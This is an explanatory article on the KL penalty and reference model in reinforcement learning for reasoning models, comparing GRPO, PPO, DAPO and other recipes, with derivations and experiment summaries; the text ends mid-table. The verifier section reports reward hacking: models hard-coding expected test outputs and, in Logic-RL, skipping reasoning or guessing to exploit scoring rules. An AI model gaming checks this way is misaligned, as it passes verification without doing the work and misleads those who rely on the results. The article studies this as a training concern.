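# Removing and resetting the reference model in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

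## The reference model and the KL penalty

A large language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning (RL) treats this distribution as a policy. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

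Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the policy can move far from the model it started as. To limit this, developers have long added a penalty to the training objective that grows as the policy diverges from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a coefficient β (beta) sets its weight. Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have removed the penalty. Others have kept it but replaced the reference model with newer ones during training.

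### One training step

RL for reasoning models relies mostly on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the generated code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second neural network, the reward model, learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and supplies the score.

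For example, given the prompt "What remainder does 7 to the power 100 leave after division by 5?", the policy generates 16 responses, each with some working and a final answer in a box. A short program checks whether the box contains the correct answer, 1, and gives each response a score of 1 or 0. If four are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an "advantage" of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct responses and lowers it for the tokens in the other twelve. If all 16 had been wrong, every advantage would be zero and the rewards for this prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

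The group size comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its first widely known reasoning models. Each step there used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece, so 512 responses in all. Over 10,400 such steps the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. (The reward also had a part for correct formatting, which the example leaves out.)

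### Three policies and one objective

This loop uses three versions of the model. The current policy is the one whose weights the update changes. The sampling policy is the recent copy that generated the responses in the batch. The reference model is an older copy, usually the checkpoint where RL began, and is used only to supply probabilities for the KL penalty. In DeepSeek-R1, the program generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the sampling policy was never more than 15 updates behind the current one, while the reference model could be up to 400 updates behind.

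DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\frac{L_{i,t}-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}{G\,n_i}\right]$$

where

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model;
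- the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts $q$ and over groups of $G$ responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$ from the sampling policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$;
- $n_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $t$ marks a position in it;
- $L_{i,t}$ is the clipped reward term, the smaller of $\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i$ and the same product with $\rho_{i,t}$ held between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$;
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token at position $t$ under the current policy, divided by its probability under the sampling policy;
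- $\hat A_i$ is the advantage, the response's reward minus the group mean, over the group's standard deviation;
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far the ratio $\rho$ may move before clipping applies;
- $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

The last term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over tokens drawn from the current policy, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. This is the "reverse" KL divergence, because the current policy comes first. It is large when the policy puts probability on text that is improbable under the reference. Training code estimates it from the sampled tokens, which can be done in more than one way.

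GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Both algorithms use the same clipped term, but PPO computes advantages with a separately trained value model, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. In RLHF, PPO users usually subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it in the objective.

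### Clipping limits a step, not a journey

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value that worked best in Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments. For a token in a correct response, the clipped term rises with the token's probability until that probability reaches 1.2 times its value under the sampling policy, then stays constant. For a token in a wrong response, the term rises as the probability falls, then stays constant once the probability is below 0.8 times its value under the sampling policy. Beyond these limits, the reward no longer pushes the probability further in the same direction.

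Clipping limits the incentive to change the probability ratio, but it doesn't limit the ratio itself. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore calls it "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee". An update that raises one token's probability also changes the weights that determine every other token's probability, so ratios can overshoot the clipping range.

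Clipping limits the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability under the sampling policy. After each round, the program copies the current weights into the sampling policy, and the ratio starts again from 1. A token that gains the full factor of 1.2 in each of ten rounds ends up 6.2 times as probable as at the start. After twenty rounds the factor is 38, enough to take a token from 1% to 38%. Over thousands of steps, clipping puts no practical bound on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

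Clipping also had little effect under DeepSeek's own settings. In DeepSeekMath, the policy took only one update after each round of sampling, so the two policies were identical when the gradient was computed and every ratio was exactly 1. In the first RL stage of the main DeepSeek-R1 model, $\varepsilon$ was 10. Under the formula above, this lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping applies and places no limit on decreases. DeepSeek found that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, and warned that higher values might destabilize training.

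In the GRPO objective, only the KL term involves a policy older than the last few updates. If β is zero, no term pulls the policy back toward where training began. The starting point still matters, because training changes the weights gradually.

Some methods measure the KL penalty from the sampling policy instead. Schulman and colleagues tested one such penalty as an alternative to clipping. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL variant 0.74, and training with neither −0.39. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also measures the penalty from the sampling policy and notes that this removes the need for a separate reference model. Like clipping, these penalties restrain each step. In what follows, "KL penalty" means the penalty measured from the reference model.

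### The policy that maximizes the penalized objective

What policy would the penalty lead to if training worked perfectly? Set aside clipping and sampling, and fix one prompt. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

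$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses a similar proof, but the result is much older than language models.

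In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so the formula covers both RLHF and verifiable rewards. However, the formula describes an ideal, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that PPO and GRPO optimize surrogate objectives that only approximate it.

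### A worked example with 0/1 rewards

With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula becomes very simple. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. Every correct response gets the factor $\exp(1/\beta)$ and every wrong one gets the factor 1, so the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, go up by exactly $\exp(1/\beta)$:

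$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) gives the identity in this form. It is a special case of a more general result for training on several attempts at once, which Matrenok, Menet and colleagues prove in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.2.

| Reference success rate | Ideal success rate, β = 1 | Ideal success rate, β = 0.2 |
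|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

The top row is the boundary case in which the reference model never succeeds. The optimum is then the reference model itself, because multiplying a success probability of zero by any factor still gives zero. A real language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so in practice the problem arises when no sampled response is correct.

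The table also shows how weak the penalty is at the β values people use. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04 (with a learned reward model) and DeepSeek-R1 set it to 0.001. For a reward of one point, the formula gives a factor of about 70 billion at the first value and a number with more than 400 digits at the second. GRPO's β is not exactly the formula's β, because GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, but for 0/1 scores that deviation is at most 0.5, so the division increases the reward's weight relative to the penalty. In theory, then, a penalty this small barely limits accuracy. At β = 0.001, a policy 100 nats away from its reference loses 0.1 of a reward point. A 10,000-token response reaches 100 nats if each token contributes 0.01 nats.

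### A vanishing penalty and no penalty

One might expect a tiny β to be as good as none. In the ideal case it is not.

As β shrinks toward zero, the odds factor grows without bound and the ideal policy's success rate approaches 100%. Every correct response has the same factor, so correct responses keep their relative proportions from the reference model. The limit is the reference model conditioned on being correct, which is the distribution you get by sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the filtered model and shows that it is the closest to the reference in KL divergence of all policies that are always correct. The divergence is $\log(1/p)$ nats, which is 1.4 when the reference succeeds a quarter of the time and 4.6 when it succeeds once in a hundred.

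Dymetman's toy example has five possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three responses are correct. The filtered model assigns them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and assigns zero to the two incorrect ones.

At β = 0 the objective is just the expected reward, so the filtered model is no longer the only optimum. It scores 1, but so does any other mixture of the three correct responses, including a policy that always gives the second one. Matrenok and colleagues accordingly call KL regularization "a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies". Any positive β breaks the tie, because the filtered model lies 0.69 nats from the reference and the policy that repeats the second response lies 1.51 nats away. At β = 0.001, however, the resulting difference in the objective is under a thousandth of a point, which may be too small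 to affect a noisy training run.

With no penalty, the training dynamics determine which of the tied policies the model reaches. In a simple softmax policy, where each response has its own adjustable score, the gradient raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability, so correct responses that are already common gain fastest. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, study a model of this kind in which the policy first selects a reasoning strategy and then executes it. Without KL regularization, they write, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies with the largest initial probability. With a vanishing but positive β, it converges to the base policy conditioned on the strategies that survive training. In Dymetman's example, the first result would put all the probability on the response that began at 0.22, and the second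 would preserve the 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 split. Both results assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps and training prompts that do not interfere with one another, none of which holds in a real run.

Dymetman doubts that the gentler limit is reachable in practice, even with the penalty on. A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and when it cannot represent the filtered model, the result depends on which available policy scores next best. He compares two candidates. One is correct 93% of the time and otherwise close to the filtered model's proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. In his example, the lopsided policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, because its five extra points of accuracy then outweigh its extra KL. Lowering β to get more accuracy can thus push toward the concentration that the penalty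 should prevent. The evidence is a five-response calculation and a toy experiment, so how strong the effect is in large models is an open empirical question.

### Why RLHF used the penalty

The penalty came to reasoning models from RLHF, where a reward model learns from human judgments of responses that an earlier policy produced. The reward model is accurate on text resembling those responses, but as RL changes the policy, it starts to produce text unlike them, and some of that text gets scores that are too high. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL term as a way to keep the policy in the region where the reward model can be trusted. DeepSeekMath likewise includes the penalty "to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model".

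Korbak and colleagues give a different reason for the penalty, one that would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Reward maximization on its own favours a policy that produces only the top-scoring text, and they argue that nobody wants a language model with a single output, however good. They cite a loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation when researchers trained on reward alone. In their view, the penalty makes the model's original distribution part of the goal. The argument applies equally to a maths problem with an exact answer and several good ways to reach it.

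## The reasons given for dropping the penalty

Two groups published recipes for reasoning models in March 2025 that left out the KL penalty. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that a reasoning model moves so far from its starting point that the restriction isn't needed. Liu and colleagues, in their work on Dr. GRPO, argued that verifiable rewards remove the problem the penalty was meant to solve, and that a second model takes memory and computation. DeepSeek's researchers, who kept the penalty, raised a separate concern about how one form of it affects the length of responses.

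### The policy has to move far from its start

Yu and colleagues explain their reasoning in one short paragraph. They write that RLHF aims to align the model's behaviour without letting it diverge too far from the initial model, but that a model learning to reason at length can diverge significantly, "thus this restriction is not necessary".

The premise is plausible. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba that solved almost none of the AIME 2024 problems. Early in training it hardly ever checked or revised its own reasoning, and later it did both. (How new such behaviour is remains open to doubt: Liu and colleagues found words like "wait" and "verify" in the responses of several base models before any RL, including the one from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.)

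The conclusion doesn't follow, though. If the policy has to move far, a small β or a newer reference model would allow that without dropping the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* starts from almost the same observation, that over thousands of steps the policy "can diverge significantly from the initial reference policy", but it keeps the penalty and replaces the reference every 400 steps.

The formula for the ideal policy also suggests that a large distance from a fixed reference need not make the penalty much of an obstacle. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts. With 0/1 rewards and β = 0.04, the ideal policy is still right more than 99.99% of the time. The nearest policy that is always right is only 13.8 nats from the reference, so at β = 0.001 the penalty is about 0.014 of a reward point. Real training falls short of this ideal because it can only reinforce successes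 that it samples, and it may move the policy much further from the reference than necessary.

*Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), a report on a medical reasoning model from the company TachyHealth, sets β to zero partly because the policy "diverges substantially during training regardless of the KL penalty". If that is right, the penalty wasn't restricting the policy. That would be a reason to raise β if one wanted the restriction, or to drop the penalty and save computation if one did not. It would not be evidence that the same penalty, at the same weight, was holding the model back.

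### What DAPO's score can show

DAPO became known for scoring 50% on AIME 2024, against 47% for DeepSeek's own RL run on the same base model, in half as many training steps. Its experiments don't test whether training works better without the penalty.

Yu and colleagues added changes to GRPO one at a time and reported the score after each. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Excluding responses that ran over the length limit from the loss raised this to 36%, and a higher upper limit on clipping raised it to 38%. A graded penalty for overlong responses brought it to 41%, and weighting all tokens equally, whatever the length of their response, brought it to 42%. The largest gain, to 50%, came from discarding prompts on which the sampled responses were all right or all wrong. None of these changes removes the KL penalty, and they don't say whether the plain GRPO baseline had one. Either the penalty was removed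 at an unreported point in the series, or all six results come from training without it.

The comparison with DeepSeek's 47% doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. DeepSeek may have used the same penalty in that run as for R1-Zero, but the two projects also differed in training data, clipping and other ways. Before DAPO's changes, Yu and colleagues' reproduction of GRPO already scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left critical training details out of its paper. The three-point difference between DAPO and DeepSeek is about one problem on a 30-problem exam. Yu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts, which reduces the noise from sampling responses but not the noise between training runs. DAPO's score shows that a developer can reach this level without the penalty, but not how much the penalty would have helped or hurt.

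Entropy collapse was not their reason for dropping the penalty either. They saw the randomness of the policy's token choices fall quickly and responses to some prompts become nearly identical, but they blamed the upper clipping limit. At the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping applies, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. To fix this, they raised the upper ε to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

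One of DAPO's changes, discarding prompts whose responses all get the same score, bears indirectly on the penalty. The reward doesn't move the policy on these prompts, so a KL penalty would only pull it back toward the reference. They would also make up a growing share of each batch as the model learns to solve more prompts on every attempt. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, mentions this pull as a possible source of instability. But discarding the prompts removes the problem whether or not the penalty stays.

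### Verifiers and distribution shift

Liu and colleagues make a tighter argument. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward model is reliable. A rule-based verifier is not trained on responses, so it has no such region. They write that this "allows us to remove the KL term".

Much of this is right. A program that checks whether the box contains 1 gives the same result however strange the surrounding text has become. They also make only the modest claim that removing the penalty is permissible. To support the further claim that removal may improve results, they cite Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that compared training with and without the penalty. They set β to zero throughout their own study, so neither version has the penalty when they compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO.

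The weak point is the assumption that a verifier's errors don't depend on the policy. A verifier checks something narrower than what the developer wants, such as whether code passes the tests rather than whether it works. Suppose the reference model writes a sound program 8% of the time, and 0.1% of the time writes one that passes only because it hard-codes the expected outputs. Nearly 99% of the passing programs are then sound. If RL makes the two kinds equally common, only half of the passing programs are sound, even though the verifier is unchanged. The verifier has become less reliable because the responses changed, which is another case of distribution shift.

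In the ideal case, the penalty would prevent this, because it would preserve the reference model's proportions and so keep the hard-coded programs at about 1% of the passing ones. But it gives very weak protection at the weights developers use. A policy that writes only hard-coded programs is 6.9 nats from the reference, compared with 2.5 for the ideal mixture. This difference adds 0.004 of a reward point to the penalty at β = 0.001, and would add 0.18 at DeepSeekMath's 0.04. So the argument for removal fails where a wrong method can satisfy the verifier, but a penalty of the usual size would not help much there either.

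Such loopholes occur in practice. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Under their early scoring rules, the model skipped the reasoning section, filled it with a stock phrase, or guessed repeatedly. The researchers rewrote the rules until they considered the reward nearly unhackable. Adly and colleagues, who trained on multiple-choice medical questions, warn that a model can reach the right option through faulty reasoning; with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

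The argument also covers fewer cases when part of the reward again comes from a learned model. In the second RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, reward models scored general tasks such as writing and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because training on their rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking. According to Zhang and colleagues, ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 uses language models to check answers that simple rules handle badly. A language model judge can be wrong about unfamiliar text in the same way as a reward model, so the original reason for the penalty applies here too.

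Liu and colleagues also treat guarding against an unreliable reward as the penalty's only purpose, so they do not answer Korbak and colleagues' argument for preserving the original model's variety.

### The cost of a second model

Removing the penalty certainly saves resources. How much it saves depends on the training system.

PPO with a learned reward can require four large models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO with verifiable rewards needs only the first two, and dropping the penalty removes the reference model as well. Clipping also needs probabilities from an older policy, but the system can record those while it generates responses. For a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, the reference weights take up 64 gigabytes, which is most of the memory of a single high-end GPU.

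The reference model needs much less memory and computation than the policy, however. It isn't trained, so it has no gradients or optimizer state to store, and it needs only one forward pass over each sampled response to compute the token probabilities. By the usual rule of thumb, a training pass takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the reference model adds roughly a third to the computation of one training pass, not counting the generation of responses. It doesn't need to stay in GPU memory either. In the training system that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, a separate module loads the reference model, runs it over the finished responses, and then moves it to ordinary memory or disk. For DeepSeek's model, which has 671 billion parameters, the penalty mostly added time and data transfer.

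Developers who train only a small adapter on top of frozen weights may not need a second copy of the model. If the adapter starts with no effect, the frozen weights are the reference model, and switching the adapter off gives the reference model's probabilities.

The largest reported saving in GPU memory and time comes from *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. The method drops the penalty and GRPO's reward normalization, and learns only from responses that are both correct and short enough. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about half the GPU memory and half the time per step of an RL baseline. Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to both removing the reference model and training on fewer responses, so it is unclear how much comes from removing the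 reference model alone.

Saving compute can justify dropping the penalty if it does nothing useful. Otherwise, how much compute the penalty is worth depends on what it achieves, which the other arguments were supposed to establish.

### The length of responses

Reasoning models usually write longer responses as RL proceeds. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the penalty may discourage this when it is subtracted from the reward at every token, as is usual with PPO. A longer response is then penalized at more tokens, so the policy has an incentive to stop early.

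If each token adds 0.01 nats to the KL divergence and β = 0.04, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.4, while a right answer of 10,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 4. The totals are −0.4 and −3, so the short wrong answer scores higher. At β = 0.001 the right answer scores higher, 0.9 to −0.01, but the penalty still grows with length. Late in training, DeepSeek allowed responses of up to 65,536 tokens, and a response of that length would have a penalty of about 0.66 at the same β and KL per token.

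GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. PPO credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so a token that continues the response rather than ending it is also penalized for the KL of everything that follows. In GRPO, the penalty at each position depends only on the probabilities at that position, so the choice to continue is not penalized for the KL of later tokens. This makes GRPO somewhat less faithful to the ideal objective, which penalizes the KL of the whole response.

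DeepSeek's argument is about where the penalty goes, which the researchers presented as a difference between PPO and GRPO. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer with a penalty in the loss. Xie and colleagues also moved the KL term from the reward to the loss, and their model's responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. They had no run without the penalty, so responses might have grown faster without it. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses PPO, did find that the penalty held response length down.

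Longer responses aren't always better, either. Liu and colleagues found that part of the growth in response length under GRPO comes from a flaw in its objective. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong response of 10,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as strongly as one in a wrong response of 1,000. The policy therefore learns to make its wrong responses longer. Dr. GRPO removes the division, and in their experiments this stopped wrong responses from continually growing. A penalty that discouraged length would have suppressed some of this waste along with useful reasoning.

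### Which recipes dropped it

Zhang and colleagues recorded which early reproductions kept the penalty. The table combines their record with the developers' own reports. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

| Recipe | Starting model | KL penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B base | none | 50.0 |
| SRPO | Qwen2.5-32B base | none | 50.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B base | none | 48.1 |
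| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 43.3 |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | MiMo-7B base | none | 56.4 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | none | 79.7 |
| Light-R1 | 14B model, already fine-tuned on long reasoning | kept | 74.0 |
| Logic-RL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | kept | not comparable |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | kept, with a moving reference | 77.9 |

The scores don't show whether the penalty helps, because the recipes started from different models. These ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and some had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs before RL began. Three recipes started from Qwen2.5-32B, but none of them used the penalty.

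Some recipes don't fit the two categories. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 includes a KL-type term, but measures it from the sampling policy rather than a reference model. The survey by Zhang and colleagues prints Dr. GRPO's objective with a KL term, but its discussion lists Dr. GRPO among the recipes without a penalty, and Liu and colleagues set β to zero.

Later developers have often relied on these early papers when dropping the penalty. In June 2025, Adly and colleagues cited DAPO among the studies that "demonstrate" that KL constraints are not essential for stable training, though DAPO does not test this. Zhao and colleagues repeated the verifier argument in February 2026 and extended it to rewards for brevity, which a program can also check exactly. Of the recipes in the table, only Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1 dropped the penalty based on their own comparisons.

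This record covers only developers who publish their methods. Yu and colleagues complained in March 2025 that OpenAI's post on o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details. DeepSeek has since published the penalty's coefficient and the interval between reference resets. A developer that publishes neither could be using any of the arrangements described here.

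## Training with and without the penalty

To test the penalty cleanly, developers train the same model twice with the same data and settings, changing only β. Few have published such a test. Removing the penalty helped in three projects, made little difference in two, and caused training to collapse in another. Most of these tests take up a paragraph or two in a paper about something else, and some papers show curves without stating the scores.

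### Three projects that did better without it

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At each step the policy generated 64 responses to each of 128 prompts and was then updated once. As in DeepSeekMath, clipping has no effect with a single update per batch, so without the penalty no term in the objective limited how far the policy could move.

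They tested two forms of the KL penalty on the 7-billion-parameter model, one added to the loss and one subtracted from the reward at each token, and compared runs with different combinations of the two. Subtracting KL from the reward changes the training reward, so they judged the runs by their average score on MATH500 (competition problems), AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They also tracked response length. The run with neither form of the penalty was the most stable, had the best final average, and showed the best growth in response length.

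DeepSeek's argument about response length can't fully explain this. It applies to a penalty in the reward, but Hu and colleagues report that a penalty in the loss slowed training too. They also mention that the penalty requires computation and adds a setting to tune.

This result is hard to use quantitatively. Hu and colleagues show the comparison as curves and don't state β or the length of the runs in the text. If they used a β typical of RLHF, such as DeepSeekMath's 0.04, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a β of 0.001. For scale, the 7B model they released, trained without the penalty, scored 81.4% on MATH500, 17.9% on AIME 2024 and 36.6% on GPQA Diamond, an average of 45.3%.

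They ran a similar comparison on a Llama 3.1 model that they had first fine-tuned on long worked solutions. They varied the KL term in the loss together with λ, a PPO setting that controls how credit for the final reward spreads back over earlier tokens. The best combination was λ = 1 with no KL term. They also write that early experiments with the penalty in the reward had harmed the model's reasoning, but they give no figures.

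He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started the KL test in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs and that already reasoned at length. Their recipe trains in stages and raises the limit on text length at each new stage, which saves computation early on. They ran one first stage with β = 0.001, using the distilled model as the reference. They then resumed from that checkpoint twice, once with β still at 0.001 and once with β = 0. Both second stages allowed 16,000 tokens, used 256 prompts per step with 16 responses each, and included a bonus that kept the randomness of the policy's token choices above a set level.

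With β at 0.001, the penalty quickly drove the policy's KL divergence from the reference model back toward zero. Once the two models were close, the AIME 2024 score improved little. He et al. concluded that the penalty hinders further improvement, "particularly in the later stages", and set β to zero in every stage for the models they released.

The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion better than it supports the decision for every stage. Both runs inherited a first stage trained with the penalty, so they provide no evidence on whether the penalty hurt that stage. He and colleagues also didn't try replacing the reference with the first-stage checkpoint, which would have removed the pull toward the old model while keeping a penalty.

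β was the same in both stages, yet the policy moved away from the reference in the first and back toward it in the second. The length limit may be one reason. In a related model's first stage, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of responses initially ran over the limit and scored zero, so the policy learned to write less. Its average response on AIME 2024 fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Raising the limit removes much of the reward for being brief, so the policy could then drift back toward the reference's longer style with little loss of reward. If so, the penalty in the second stage partly reversed an adjustment to a limit that no longer applied.

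Another possible reason is that the penalty also acted on prompts where the reward had no influence. He and colleagues exclude from the reward term any prompt whose responses all get the same score, and warn that keeping such prompts would raise the relative weight of the KL loss. But their formula for the KL test sums the KL term over every prompt in the batch, and their code may have done the same. They tested neither explanation.

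In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) turned to the penalty because their training was unstable. They started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that had already gone through extensive RL, and trained it to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup over a standard PyTorch version, and a wrong one scored zero. The model had four attempts at each task and saw the results of earlier attempts before each new one.

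After about 40 steps, the policy began to behave strangely. QwQ-32B always opens its reasoning with "Okay, ", but the trained model started to produce openings such as "Okay Amigos". The share of odd openings rose from around step 48, and repetitive nonsense followed about 15 steps later. Baronio and colleagues added a KL penalty to the loss, with β at 0.001 and at 0.01, but it slowed learning and didn't make training more stable. In their plot, the training reward levelled off at β = 0.001 and was higher without the penalty (β = 0).

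Two other changes together delayed the nonsense until step 100. One was to divide each response's loss by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, instead of by the response's length. The other was to cap the size of the gradient at 0.05. Because the changes were made together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

The Kevin result is weaker evidence about final quality than about speed. The measure is training reward, and the penalty is designed to give up some reward to keep the model close to the reference. A slower rise is therefore expected, though a plateau at such a small β is more surprising. The Kevin runs generally lasted 40 to 50 steps because each took several days. If the KL runs were that short, they ended at about the point where the first symptoms normally appeared, leaving little chance to see a stabilizing effect.

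### Little difference, and a collapse

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) mainly study a reward for concise answers in *Self-Aligned Reward*, but they also trained a plain GRPO baseline with and without the penalty. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on maths problems, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each. With the penalty at β = 0.001, the model's accuracy averaged 53.37% over five maths benchmarks, up from 41.48% before training. Without the penalty, it averaged 53.97%.

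The 0.6-point gap is small next to the gain of about 12 points from training. It is also close to the sampling error of each average, which is roughly 0.4 points because the five benchmarks contain about 13,700 questions. That estimate leaves out variation between training runs. The choice of algorithm mattered much more, since PPO with the same reward reached only 48.95%.

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) also saw little difference between training with and without the penalty, on a task quite unlike maths. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to play Twenty Questions, in which the model asks yes/no questions to find a secret word. They first fine-tuned the models on 8,918 example turns, then used RL to train only a small adapter on top of frozen weights. This already restricts how the model can change,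 which may reduce the penalty's effect, but that is a guess.

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models, which accept video as well as text, to answer questions about the layout of scenes. Training collapsed when β was zero, but a β of 0.0001 prevented the collapse. That is a tenth of the β that slowed learning in Kevin and Skywork-OR1.

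In an October 2025 study of GRPO's stability, only strong regularization with the penalty reduced instability, and it lowered accuracy.

The table sets five of the comparisons side by side.

| Study | Starting model | Measured by | β tested against 0 | Effect of removing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | average of three benchmarks | not stated | higher average, longer responses |
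| He and colleagues | 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, after one stage of RL | AIME 2024 | 0.001 | score no longer stalled |
| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B | training reward on GPU code | 0.001 | reward no longer levelled off |
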